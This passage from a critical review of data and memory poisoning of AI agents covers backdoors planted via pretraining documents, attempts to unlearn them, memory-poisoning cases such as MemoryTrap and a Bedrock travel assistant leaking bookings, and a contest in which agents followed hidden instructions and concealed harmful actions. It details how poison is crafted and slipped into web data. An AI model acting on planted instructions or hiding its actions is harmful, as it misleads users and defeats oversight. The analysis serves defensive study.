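A user who gives the largest agent one request with the ordinary trigger therefore has about an even chance of getting the attacker's command. The researchers defend the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care which machine he gets into. But the measure repeats one request 32 times, while a deployed agent would meet the trigger in different requests. If every request with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of requests would succeed at least once in 32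 attempts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests.

Clean post-training hardly weakened the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the 4B model's 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after the second stage and 92.7% after the third. Straight after pretraining, it had averaged only 30.2% across three runs and was 1.3% in one of them. The model hadn't yet learned the chat format used for the requests, so a developer testing it then could have missed a backdoor that appeared once the model became useful.

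The poisoned agents were also as capable as clean ones. They never wrote the attacker's command in response to the 300 ordinary requests in a separate test set, and models trained without poison never wrote it at all.

### How ordinary is the ordinary trigger?

The large difference between the two triggers may be due to the triggers, the requests or both, because each trigger was tested with its own set of requests. With the rare trigger, the agents got routine tasks such as checking files or logs, and the researchers removed any request to download or install something. With the ordinary trigger, the agents got requests to set up software, and one published example is a request for a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script fits the setup requests much better than the routine tasks.

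The control tests don't resolve this. Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from the rare-trigger requests and found that poisoned models then wrote the command in at most 0.06% of responses. They don't report the equivalent test for the setup requests, in which the path would contain another company's name, so the 92.7% could partly reflect models that learned to run the attacker's script for any setup request. Such models would still be dangerous, but they would be less targeted and easier to catch in testing.

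The experiment also tested very little of what an agent normally does. The agent wrote one response per request, and a program searched the response for the command without running the command. Another model judged that, in a sample of these commands, 98.5% of those with ordinary triggers and 93.7% of those with rare triggers would have worked if run. The experiment shows that a backdoor can last until a model learns to write commands, but not how the backdoor behaves over a long task with tool results and errors.

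### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The poisoned documents were either demonstrations or declarations. Demonstrations are invented conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. Declarations are ordinary-looking documents, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change, which state that the command runs when the trigger is present. For the accounts agent, a demonstration would be a transcript of an agent paying an invoice that carries the reference code. A declaration might be a page from a payments manual stating that invoices with this code should be paid to the account printed on them.

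Demonstrations barely worked, even though they resemble what the attacker wants the agent to do. For the 4B model with the ordinary trigger, they reached 3.2% on the 32-attempt measure, compared with 92.7% for declarations. With the rare trigger, they reached 0.0%, compared with 10.5%.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while declarations teach it something closer to a fact, which training on terminal use doesn't contradict. The demonstrations were also at a disadvantage because, unlike declarations, they depend on a chat format, and the attacker doesn't know which one the developer will use. The researchers therefore wrote them in 32 public formats and left out the one the agent would use.

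However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the document's form, because the declarations came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20. The researchers consider variety important for making the backdoor carry over to new situations, so a fairer comparison would give both kinds the same variety. It would also be useful to know how well demonstrations work when the attacker guesses the format correctly, since many developers use public formats.

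Poisoned data written as plain statements is hard to filter out of a training set. A filter can look for text laid out as a conversation, but a false sentence in a technical note has no such layout.

### Number or share in agents

Hu and colleagues also ran tests with less poison, each with a single training run. In three of them, they kept the number of poisoned documents at 50,000 while increasing the size of both the model and the corpus. All three used declarations and the rare trigger.

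| Model size | Corpus | Poison rate | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three rates should be similar if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and should fall from top to bottom if only their share mattered. They fit neither pattern, but that could easily be due to chance. In the main experiment, three runs of the 4B model under identical conditions gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. The 1.7B model had lower rates in that experiment, from 0.3% to 9.4%, even with ten times as many poisoned documents. Because model size also changed, the table can't be used to tell whether number or share matters.

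Five other runs used 250 documents, the number that had been enough to produce gibberish, and the attack never succeeded. But Souly and colleagues' documents were longer, averaging 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens of poison. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so it took 2,500 of them to reach a similar total. With 2,500 documents, four runs gave 32-attempt success rates between zero and 1.4%. The highest came from the 4B model and corresponds to 0.07% per attempt.

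So an attacker who needs an exact command to survive post-training appears to need much more poisoned text than one who wants gibberish straight after pretraining. That doesn't show that the required amount grows with the corpus, because an attack could need the same large number of documents however much clean data surrounds them. Testing this would take repeated training runs of one model, with the amount of poison fixed and the amount of clean data varied.

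The effect of model size is clearer, at least over the range tested. In the main experiment, all three models were trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text, and with declarations the larger ones were more vulnerable to both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable. This is an extrapolation, because commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters and go through more training on more data.

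### Can a developer train a backdoor away?

A developer who downloads a model may suspect it has a backdoor without knowing the trigger. For text models, researchers have proposed installing a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to stop responding to that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method on tool-calling agents built on one model, Qwen3-8B.

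The procedure has three stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes the model with backdoor A. The trigger might be the user's city, internet address or language, and the action might be transferring money, deleting a file or changing a password.
2. The defender fine-tunes the model with backdoor B, which has a different trigger and a different action, because he doesn't know A's.
3. The defender trains the model on tasks that contain B's trigger but show the agent behaving properly. This is called unlearning.

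The poisoned examples also taught the model to write a short phrase announcing that it had detected the trigger. This let the researchers measure separately whether the model recognised a trigger and whether it carried out the action.

The paper reports that the second stage alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors "across 115 experiments", but the denominator for that percentage is 100, not 115. The appendix gives the full count.

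| Result of the second stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| A erased | 56 |
| A's trigger still recognised, but A's action gone | 19 |
| A partly survived | 10 |
| A survived | 15 |
| B failed to install | 15 |

Counting the failures to install B, which a defender would also have to deal with, the second stage erased A in 49% of attempts.

Huang and colleagues call the 19 cases in the second row rerouting, because A's trigger can now set off B's action. In 8 of the 19 it did so at least half the time. They also found pairs among the 56 "erased" backdoors in which A's trigger still set off B's action without the announcement. In the introduction they describe the defender's backdoor as having a harmless response, but in the experiments they drew B from the same list of attacks as A, so its action was harmful too. A defender who stopped after the second stage might have replaced one unauthorised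 payment with another. Giving B a harmless action could avoid this, but Huang and colleagues don't test whether that would displace A as well.

When backdoors A and B had the same general type of trigger, such as two cities or two languages, training on B always at least partly overwrote A. A defender could try to exploit this by installing one backdoor of each type they can think of, but the pattern might not hold outside the experiment. Triggers of the same type also shared the same announcement phrase in these experiments, and the researchers think this is why B overwrote A. An attacker has no reason to use the defender's phrase, or any phrase at all.

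### After unlearning

Huang and colleagues report that the third stage removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. They give detailed results for 40 runs. In 22 of these, the agent learned to ignore B's trigger and do the user's task, and A's success rate ended below 5% in 21. In the other 18, the agent learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and A's success rate ended below 5% in 14. These runs over-represent backdoors that hadn't fully survived the second stage, so they may make unlearning look somewhat more effective against the hardest cases than it is.

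It also isn't clear how much the defensive backdoor contributed, because the experiments don't compare it with fine-tuning on clean data alone for the same length of time. Clean fine-tuning left the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* almost untouched, which suggests the defensive backdoor does help. But that study used different models, tasks and training settings, any of which could explain the difference.

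An attacker can make the defender's job harder by installing several backdoors at once. When the researchers installed two to four, the second stage erased only 28 of 78 backdoors (36%). Unlearning the defender's own backdoor afterwards still brought the original ones below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

The way the attacker makes his examples may matter more. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the second stage, with success rates of 54% to 77%, and rebuilt them with trajectories from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the second stage erased four of the five. Something in the style of the trajectories affects how long a backdoor lasts, so an attacker could try several teachers and keep the most durable result. The sample is very small, and the researchers describe the effect as a tendency.

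Unlearning can also stop an action without removing the model's ability to recognise the trigger. After the version of unlearning that taught refusal, the models still announced B's trigger every time, although they hardly ever acted on it. The researchers also found traces of the original backdoor in the intermediate layers of one model where it no longer worked. *Sleeper Agents* had raised the related worry that training a text model against harmful behaviour might teach it to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a little more training could bring an erased backdoor back. That would be important for the accounts company to know before it fine-tunes a decontaminated model on its own cases.

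### Valid actions and poisoned environments

An attack on an agent has to produce output that works as an action, a requirement with no close equivalent in the text experiments. A wrong answer about a supplier can mislead a clerk even if it's badly worded, but a payment request with a digit missing from the account number fails. Hu and colleagues used a fixed command, which is the easiest case because the model can reproduce it word for word. They didn't test commands that the agent must adapt to the system it's working on. Format matters too, since the coding-agent backdoors that Syros and colleagues built often failed in a program where commands take a different form.

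The other is that agents produce some of their own training data by acting in an environment, which an attacker may be able to change. *Malice in Agentland* showed that a hidden instruction in a page or tool can enter a training set this way. An attacker may therefore need fewer uploads than poisoned examples. To put 250 poisoned documents into web text, someone has to write and publish each one, but an agent may visit the same page in its environment hundreds of times. If the accounts company runs 1,000 practice cases that all use one supplier's price list, and the agent obeys a hidden command there in one case out of ten, a single upload produces 100 poisoned trajectories.

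## Does poison do more harm in a system that acts than in one that reports?

Writers on agent security often argue that it does. *SoK* (2026), a review of agents that search for their own documents, points out that every search is a new opportunity to find planted text. An agent that finds it may change its plan, call the wrong tool or leak information. In full, the argument makes six claims:

- No person stands between the error and its effect.
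- Some actions are irreversible.
- The agent holds credentials that the attacker lacks.
- An agent takes many steps, so it has many chances to meet the poison.
- The agent reads its own outputs again later.
- The user may see a completed task and no sign of trouble.

Suppose that a planted document has reached the model. In a reporting system, let $r$ be the chance that the answer repeats the false claim and $h$ the chance that a reader then acts on it. In an agent, let $a$ be the chance that the model requests the harmful action and $b$ the chance that a rule or a person blocks it. For a single task with equal stakes, acting is more dangerous if

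$$a(1-b) > r\,h.$$

Poisoning experiments usually measure $r$ or $a$. They seldom measure $h$, which takes human readers.

### A person in between

Suppose that the poison gives a wrong account number for a supplier, who complains after five missing payments. An agent that accepts the number every time makes all five. If a clerk reads a recommendation before each payment and notices the wrong number 30% of the time, the expected number of wrong payments is

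$$0.7 + 0.7^2 + 0.7^3 + 0.7^4 + 0.7^5 \approx 1.9,$$

because noticing once ends the series. The 30% is invented, and the sum treats the five checks as independent. A clerk who has stopped checking would approve all five.

A system that reports may also do less harm because a person who sees its doubts has a reason to check before acting, while an agent may act despite them. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedules. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools. The models made the harmful tool call for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated 3 or lower, depending on the model.

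Gemini-3.6-Flash, the most cautious of the five, refused every notice that asked for a payment or a password. It still made the harmful call for 48% of the notices about schedules, locations and procedures, even though it rated them 1.7 on average. The forged supplier rule in the accounts agent's corpus is more like those notices because it looks like routine administration.

Some of these harmful calls happened because the user had asked for the action outright. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, the share of distrusted notices that led to a harmful call fell from 67% to 27%. Leaving out the rating question raised the rate of harmful calls by an average of 15 percentage points. Most working agents never get such a question, so the main results may understate how readily they would act. The experiment also doesn't test retrieval, because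 the notices were in the prompt rather than in a poisoned store.

### Irreversible actions and borrowed credentials

A wrong recommendation about which bank account to pay does no harm until somebody follows it. If an agent makes the transfer itself, the money may be unrecoverable by the time the supplier complains, and a file it deletes is lost if nobody kept a backup. Other actions, such as adding a calendar entry or drafting a payment for approval, are easy to reverse. The poisoning experiments measure how many harmful actions occur but not how many an operator could undo, so the claim that some are irreversible is based on what is known about the actions.

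The claim about credentials is stronger. A supplier who can upload a price list to a shared folder can't log in to the company's bank. But if the accounts agent follows instructions in that price list, it acts for him under its own login, so his write access to the folder gives him use of the payment tool. A reporting system may also hold credentials for reading confidential documents, but it has no payment tool to misuse. The danger depends on which tools the developer has connected, and permission limits can reduce it.

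Tools also provide a place to stop the attack, because a program can intercept a tool call but not a reader's false belief. Before a payment goes out, for example, a program can check the recipient and amount against a rule. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models on forbidden requests in regulated fields and found that controls applied while the agents ran reduced information leaks in all six. The controls had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, so they worked by catching the calls.

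Some attacks on agents fail even when no safeguard blocks them, because the agent doesn't produce a working command. In AgentPoison, for example, the medical agent chose to delete data but wrote no deletion command. A system that only reports can mislead a reader with a false answer, without having to produce a valid command.

### More searches, fewer wrong answers

An agent that searches more often is more likely to retrieve a planted document, but it also has more chances to find the correct answer. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared an ordinary RAG system, which searches once before answering, with an agent that could search repeatedly and open individual documents. Both used GPT-5-mini and the same corpus of 2.68 million passages, with one planted document for each of 921 questions. The table shows how often each system gave the attacker's answer.

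| Planted document | Searches once | Searches repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain false passage | 32.8% | 11.4% |
| Plain false passage, if the first search returned it | 52.1% | 17.1% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, which calls the correct answer outdated | 83.0% | 45.9% |

Without poison, both systems were about 92% accurate, so general accuracy alone doesn't explain the agent's advantage. But Korn kept only questions for which a document with the correct answer ranked in the top ten, so the agent had a correct answer to find. The search agents in Salesforce's experiment had much harder questions and often repeated the false claim after finding no support for it.

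When Korn's agent did fail, it was more likely than the system that searched once to repeat the attacker's reasoning, which would make its wrong answers harder for a reader to dismiss. Phrases from the planted text, such as the claim that other sources are outdated, appeared in 63% of the agent's wrong answers and 34% of the other system's.

Other experiments show that agents with access to more sources don't necessarily check them. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) altered the relevant part of a search result, a program's output or another model's reply. Some agents questioned the altered result and mentioned the correct value, then gave the altered answer without warning the user. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that an agent did worse with misleading tool results than with none. A better search tool raised the agent's score when the results were genuine but didn't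 remove this harm.

All of these systems produced answers, so the results show the effect of the number of steps, not the consequences of acting. They are evidence against the simple claim that more steps mean more harm.

### Ten tasks after one poisoning

Repeated use creates another kind of exposure, because one planted text can affect many separate tasks. *MemoryDojo*, which follows a single poisoned tool result through later sessions, provides the numbers for a calculation. With the Graphiti memory system and a plain payload, the agent retrieved poison in 33.4% of later tasks and did what the attacker wanted in 23.2% of those. The chance per task was therefore

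$$p = 0.334 \times 0.232 \approx 0.078.$$

If tasks were independent, the chance of at least one bad action in ten tasks would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.078)^{10} \approx 0.55.$$

The benchmark recorded at least one in only 24.7% of runs. Part of the difference comes from run length. Runs averaged 8.6 sessions, 7.6 of them after the poisoning, but nearly half had four or fewer later tasks. If tasks are independent, a run with $n_j$ later tasks has a $1-(1-p)^{n_j}$ chance of at least one. Averaging this over the actual run lengths gives 42%.

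The remaining gap between 42% and 24.7% is too large to be chance. Bad actions clustered, averaging about 2.4 per affected run instead of the 1.4 expected if they were independent. The same calculation gives a similar result for every memory system in the benchmark.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected | Runs affected, if tasks were independent | Runs actually affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 42% | 25% |
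| Mem0 | 7.9% | 43% | 15% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 65% | 17% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 74% | 39% |
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 75% | 46% |

Clustering arises whenever some runs are riskier than others. Let $P$ be the chance of a bad action per task, which now varies from run to run. Because $(1-P)^n$ is a convex function of $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-P)^n\big] \le 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[P]\big)^n.$$

For example, suppose 26% of runs have a 30% chance of a bad action in each task and the rest have none. The average is still 7.8%, but only about 25% of ten-task runs would contain a bad action.

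Runs may differ for several reasons, which the benchmark doesn't separate. Poison matters more if it suits the task. In the benchmark's mixed series, the agent with A-MEM acted on 27% of the poison it retrieved during tasks in the attacker's chosen domain, and on 5% during other tasks. How the system stored the text may also determine whether later searches find it. One bad action can also leave a record that makes another more likely.

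The expected number of bad actions in ten tasks is $10 \times 0.078 = 0.78$ whether or not they cluster, so clustering doesn't reduce the total harm. For the accounts company, clustering means fewer affected suppliers but more wrong payments to each, so an auditor who samples a few suppliers is more likely to miss the problem. But an auditor who finds one wrong payment has a good chance of stopping several more.

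A chatbot that answers ten questions from a poisoned corpus also has ten chances to go wrong. The calculation measures reuse of the corpus, so it supports the claim that agents amplify poisoning only if the agent handles more tasks than the chatbot or its errors do more harm.

### Outputs that the system reads again

When an agent has memory, a planted text can cause more bad actions in later sessions than in the session where the agent first reads it. With Graphiti and the plain payload, the agent did what the attacker wanted in the poisoned session in 23% of runs. By the figures above, every 100 runs also led to 59 bad actions in later sessions. With Letta and the optimised payload, 100 runs led to about 26 bad actions in the poisoned session and about 350 in later ones.

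These large multiples don't depend entirely on the ability to act. In the travel tasks, the attacker wanted a certain hotel recommended, and a chatbot with memory could also recommend it in conversation after conversation. People can also feed a reporting system's errors back into it. If a clerk pastes a false answer from the system into the company wiki, and the system indexes the wiki, the next search may return that answer as a second source.

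An agent can spread poison through its own notes and payment records, without a person to copy it. No experiment described so far measures how much faster poison spreads this way than through the records of people who copy a chatbot's answers.

### A completed task and no sign of trouble

A reader can at least see a reporting system's false answer, but an agent can take a harmful action and then not mention it in its final message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested this possibility. Participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and code files that agents read during a task. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in almost every scenario, leave no clue in its final reply.

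In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent follows them, and the user misses the deadline.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so every model concealed at least some attacks. Participants knew the conversation and the target action in advance, which few real attackers would, and Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Newer models may behave differently.

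The competition always required concealment, so its rates don't show how often a harmful action stays hidden when the attacker doesn't try to hide it. It also doesn't cover false facts. An agent that treats a forged account number as real can report truthfully that it has paid the invoice, without concealing anything, and the clerk sees the message he expected.

Most agent programs log their tool calls, and the action would appear in the log in all of these cases. Dziemian and colleagues argue that the logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. That is a good reason not to rely on users to check them, but a program can search a log for payments to new accounts, and an investigator can use it afterwards to find every payment that went wrong.

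### Reports with many readers, or one powerful one

A system that only reports can do more harm than one that acts, because it can reach more people. If a million people ask a poisoned chatbot about a medicine and one in a thousand follows a false dose, the chatbot harms a thousand people, far more than the few hundred suppliers whose payments the accounts agent could misdirect. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how little protection a low $h$ gives if enough people read the answer.

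Even one reader can cause more damage than an agent with a spending limit, if he is an official who cancels a contract or closes a road because of a poisoned briefing. His decision may also be hard to trace to the briefing, which may be only one of the things he read. If a poisoned agent makes wrong payments, the company can list them and ask the bank to recover the money. The operator of a poisoned chatbot may have a list of conversations but can't tell who believed the wrong answers or what they did next.

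Whether acting is worse therefore depends partly on which systems one compares. A poisoned agent that books meeting rooms is probably less dangerous than a poisoned chatbot that gives medical advice. The argument that acting amplifies harm is most convincing when the task and the stakes stay the same and a company replaces a clerk's decision with a tool call.

### The same poison in both kinds of system

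No published experiment appears to have poisoned one store and then compared a version of a system that answers with a version that acts. The review by Truong-Le and colleagues doesn't allow that comparison either, because it excludes attacks whose only effect was an undesirable text response. *ShadowMerge* (2026) reports poisoning one type of agent memory in tests that include medical questions, online shopping and risky uses of tools, but those tasks differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

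The closest test is a small study in the appendix to *Beyond Belief*. Kanaan and colleagues wrote 20 false claims that told the reader to do something harmful, such as pay a fee or go to the wrong place. In the written version, a user asked for practical advice, and human graders judged whether the reply endorsed the claim or told the user to follow it. In the tool version, a user asked the model to carry out the action, and it could submit a form, send a payment, message contacts or add a calendar event. The researchers ran each claim five times with tools, for 100 trials per condition.

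| Model and condition | Written replies that accepted the claim | Harmful tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B, no warning | 14 of 20 (70%) | 77% |
| Gemma-2-27B, general warning about false claims | 9 of 20 (45%) | 44% |
| Gemma-2-27B, warning with an example | 8 of 20 (40%) | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warning with an example | 13 of 20 (65%) | 31% |

For Gemma, the two versions gave nearly the same results in all three conditions. In the earlier inequality, $r$ and $a$ were about equal, so any extra danger from acting would have to come from readers catching errors and from a lack of controls on tools. Llama made harmful calls about half as often as it accepted false claims in writing, although the warnings also made it less willing to carry out genuine requests.

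The samples are small, so a rate of 70% from 20 replies has a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 85%. The two versions also used different requests, and the written version counted replies that endorsed the claim even if they didn't recommend a harmful step. The near match for Gemma could therefore be a coincidence.

Comparisons that use openly harmful requests instead of poison have found larger differences. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models with tools carried out requests they had refused in chat, in the worst case 66% of them. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that process images. An agent's chat replies may therefore not predict what it will do with tools. These results are weaker evidence about poison, which usually works because the model detects nothing harmful to refuse.

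Using a tool may affect a model even if its final output is only text. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) gave nine models the same web content, either pasted into the prompt in the format of a tool result or fetched by the model itself. In eight of the nine, answers to harmful requests were more harmful when the model had fetched the content. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has taken a step towards fulfilling it. An agent that has opened the invoice and looked up the supplier might also be less likely to stop, but nobody has tested this with a forged supplier rule.

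A direct test would use one model, one poisoned corpus and the same retrieved passages, and change only how the task ends. In one version, the model would recommend an account to human participants acting as clerks, who would decide whether to pay. In another, the model would call the payment tool itself. A third would add an approval rule. Together, the three versions would measure $r$, $h$, $a$ and $b$. Each would also need to run on a clean corpus, to show errors that occur without poisoning, and on genuine changes of bank details, to detect a system that appears safe only because it refuses every payment.

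Scoring the versions fairly would take some care. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a program can check directly whether a model made a particular tool call, while a written reply needs interpretation. A chatbot that says it can't send payments hasn't necessarily spotted the forgery. The instructions would also have to match, since telling only one version to act instead of describing the steps could change the result. The test would need to be much larger than the existing one, with about 620 independent trials per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 77% at the usual 5% significance level.

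## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Businesses have tried to plant favourable notes about themselves in the memories of AI assistants, and security researchers have poisoned the memory of agents that run on two commercial products. For training data, researchers have only estimated how much planted text would get through. None of the accounts of poisoning describes a real victim who lost money or data.

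Nearly all of the accounts come from companies that sell protection. Microsoft's report ends with search queries for customers of its Defender product, and Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint recommend their own tools in their reports. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about claims of how common or serious poisoning is, but it casts less doubt on whether a demonstration worked, especially if the maker of the attacked product has reviewed the demonstration.

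### Companies that ask to be remembered

The clearest case of poisoning outside the laboratory is a marketing practice that Microsoft (2026) calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it stores a preference that the user never knowingly expressed.

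Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools supply the code for the buttons, which is advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

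These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its assistant, Copilot, no longer occur. The report's examples of serious harm, such as a business owner putting the company's reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical.

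The count could also be too low. It covers links in email, while many of the buttons are on websites. Microsoft's published queries look for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". If its researchers found the 50 prompts the same way, they would have missed any that were worded differently.

In the *MemoryDojo* experiments the poison arrived in a tool result, but here it arrives as the user's own message, so an assistant that distrusts outside content has no particular reason to distrust it. The result is mostly a biased answer that a person reads. An agent with a purchasing tool could act on the same note, but Microsoft describes no case of that.

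### A travel assistant that leaked bookings

In 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read web pages. At the end of each session, a model summarises what happened, and the platform adds the summary to the agent's standing instructions in that user's later sessions. Developers can keep these summaries for up to a year.

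The attack took advantage of the summary:

1. The attacker persuades the victim to give the assistant a link to a web page.
2. Invisible text on the page imitates the markup that separates the conversation from the instructions in the summarising prompt. The model therefore treats part of the page as instructions about what to put in the summary.
3. The assistant answers the victim normally, because the hidden text has nothing to do with the question.
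4. The summary, with the attacker's instructions in it, goes into memory.
5. Days later, the victim books another trip. The assistant makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker's server, inside a web address that it requests with its page-reading tool.

The data did leave the system, but it belonged to the researchers' own test user. Palo Alto Networks reports one demonstration and gives no success rate, and its researchers had left the platform's guardrails off. Amazon reviewed the work and replied that turning the guardrails on provides effective protection. Palo Alto Networks accepts that they would stop this attack, though its post doesn't include a test with them on. Each user had a separate memory, so the poisoned memory couldn't affect anyone else.

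### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco poisoned the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an attack called MemoryTrap. The user asked the agent to set up a code repository, the agent offered to install the packages the repository needed, and the user approved. Packages can run a script during installation, and in this attack the script rewrote the agent's memory files for every project on the machine, along with a setting that inserts text into the context before every prompt. It also turned automatic memory back on for users who had disabled it.

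At the time, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store an API key, which works like a password for a program. It gave no warning and recommended a source file that the user would share along with the code. It also advised against the usual safer options and offered to create the files.

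Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. By April 2026, Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, was describing the attack in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* as fixed. Anthropic also told Cisco that it treats anything running under the user's account as trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

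Anthropic has a point, because an attacker whose script runs on a developer's machine can steal the API key without involving the agent. *MemoryGraft* had the same weakness. Poisoning the memory gives the attacker more time, since the altered files stay in place after the installation and shape the agent's advice on unrelated projects. In the interview, Habler argues that one poisoned memory can spread to other users and agents, but Cisco's post shows it spreading only across one user's projects.

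OWASP's post on agent memory also discusses MemoryTrap, but its writer describes the work as "our recent Cisco research", so the post isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic's change to the product is better evidence that the problem was real.

Criminals already use malicious packages, the entry route that MemoryTrap depends on. The Hacker News (2026) reports on TrapDoor, a campaign that the security company Socket traced to more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions. The packages began to appear in three public package collections on 22 May 2026 and were meant to steal passwords, keys and crypto wallets from developers working on cryptocurrency and AI. TrapDoor is good evidence that attackers try to get code onto the machines where coding agents keep their memories, but weak evidence that they poison those memories, because this kind of theft doesn't require an agent.

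### A simulation that sounded like an attack

Forcepoint's work on memory poisoning, which received wide coverage in August 2026, doesn't show an attack on a real product. Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a travel assistant that reads a web page with hidden text naming a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake company.

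The accompanying proof of concept is a short Python program with no language model in it. One function searches the page for fixed phrases and saves whatever follows them. Another inserts the saved text into a ready-made reply. Many real attacks fail because the model ignores or rejects the hidden text, which this simulated agent can't do. Faizan calls the example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario".

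The program also includes a defended agent that adds 25 points to a memory's score for each suspicious feature and rejects any memory that reaches 50. The words "official" and "provider" each count as suspicious, so the agent would also reject a note naming the company's real official travel provider, even after the user had confirmed it.

Press reports made Forcepoint's work sound stronger than it was. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* presents the scenario as something Forcepoint found in its analysis. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* more accurately calls it a threat model. The TechRadar article also says such attacks have worked on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Forcepoint's post contains no tests of those products.

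### Getting poison into training data

An outsider who wants to poison a model's pretraining has to get text into data that somebody else collects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that an attacker can do this by buying expired domains that a published dataset still points to, or by editing Wikipedia. The attacker has to know the sources in advance for either method, and Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training corpus.

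Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They looked for comments in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of Dolma 3. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in their own copies of the pages with short planted questions and answers, then ran those copies through the steps that prepare web pages for training.

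| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's entire share. An attacker would reach that figure only by commenting on every page that has a comment section. But a smaller campaign might be enough. Souly and colleagues made their models write gibberish with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, most of which have no comment section. If he targeted only pages that have one, Graf and colleagues' figures imply he would need about 6,300 posts.

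That number is optimistic for the attacker, because the crawler may not visit all of those pages and a login or spam filter may stop some of the posts. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' documents.

An attack on an agent would probably take far more comments. At the same survival rate, an attacker would have to post almost 13 million to get as many poisoned documents into a corpus as Hu and colleagues used in their main experiment, though fewer documents might have worked.

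The route also doesn't work for every kind of content. Advertisers can also put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this text never reaches the training data, because the crawler's saved copy of the page doesn't include it. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of false claims.

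Graf and colleagues tested whether poison that got through would affect a model's behaviour. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. The table shows how often the models preferred the favoured company when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned.

| Model | Clean, after pretraining | Poisoned, after pretraining | Clean, after instruction tuning | Poisoned, after instruction tuning |
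|---|---|---|---|---|
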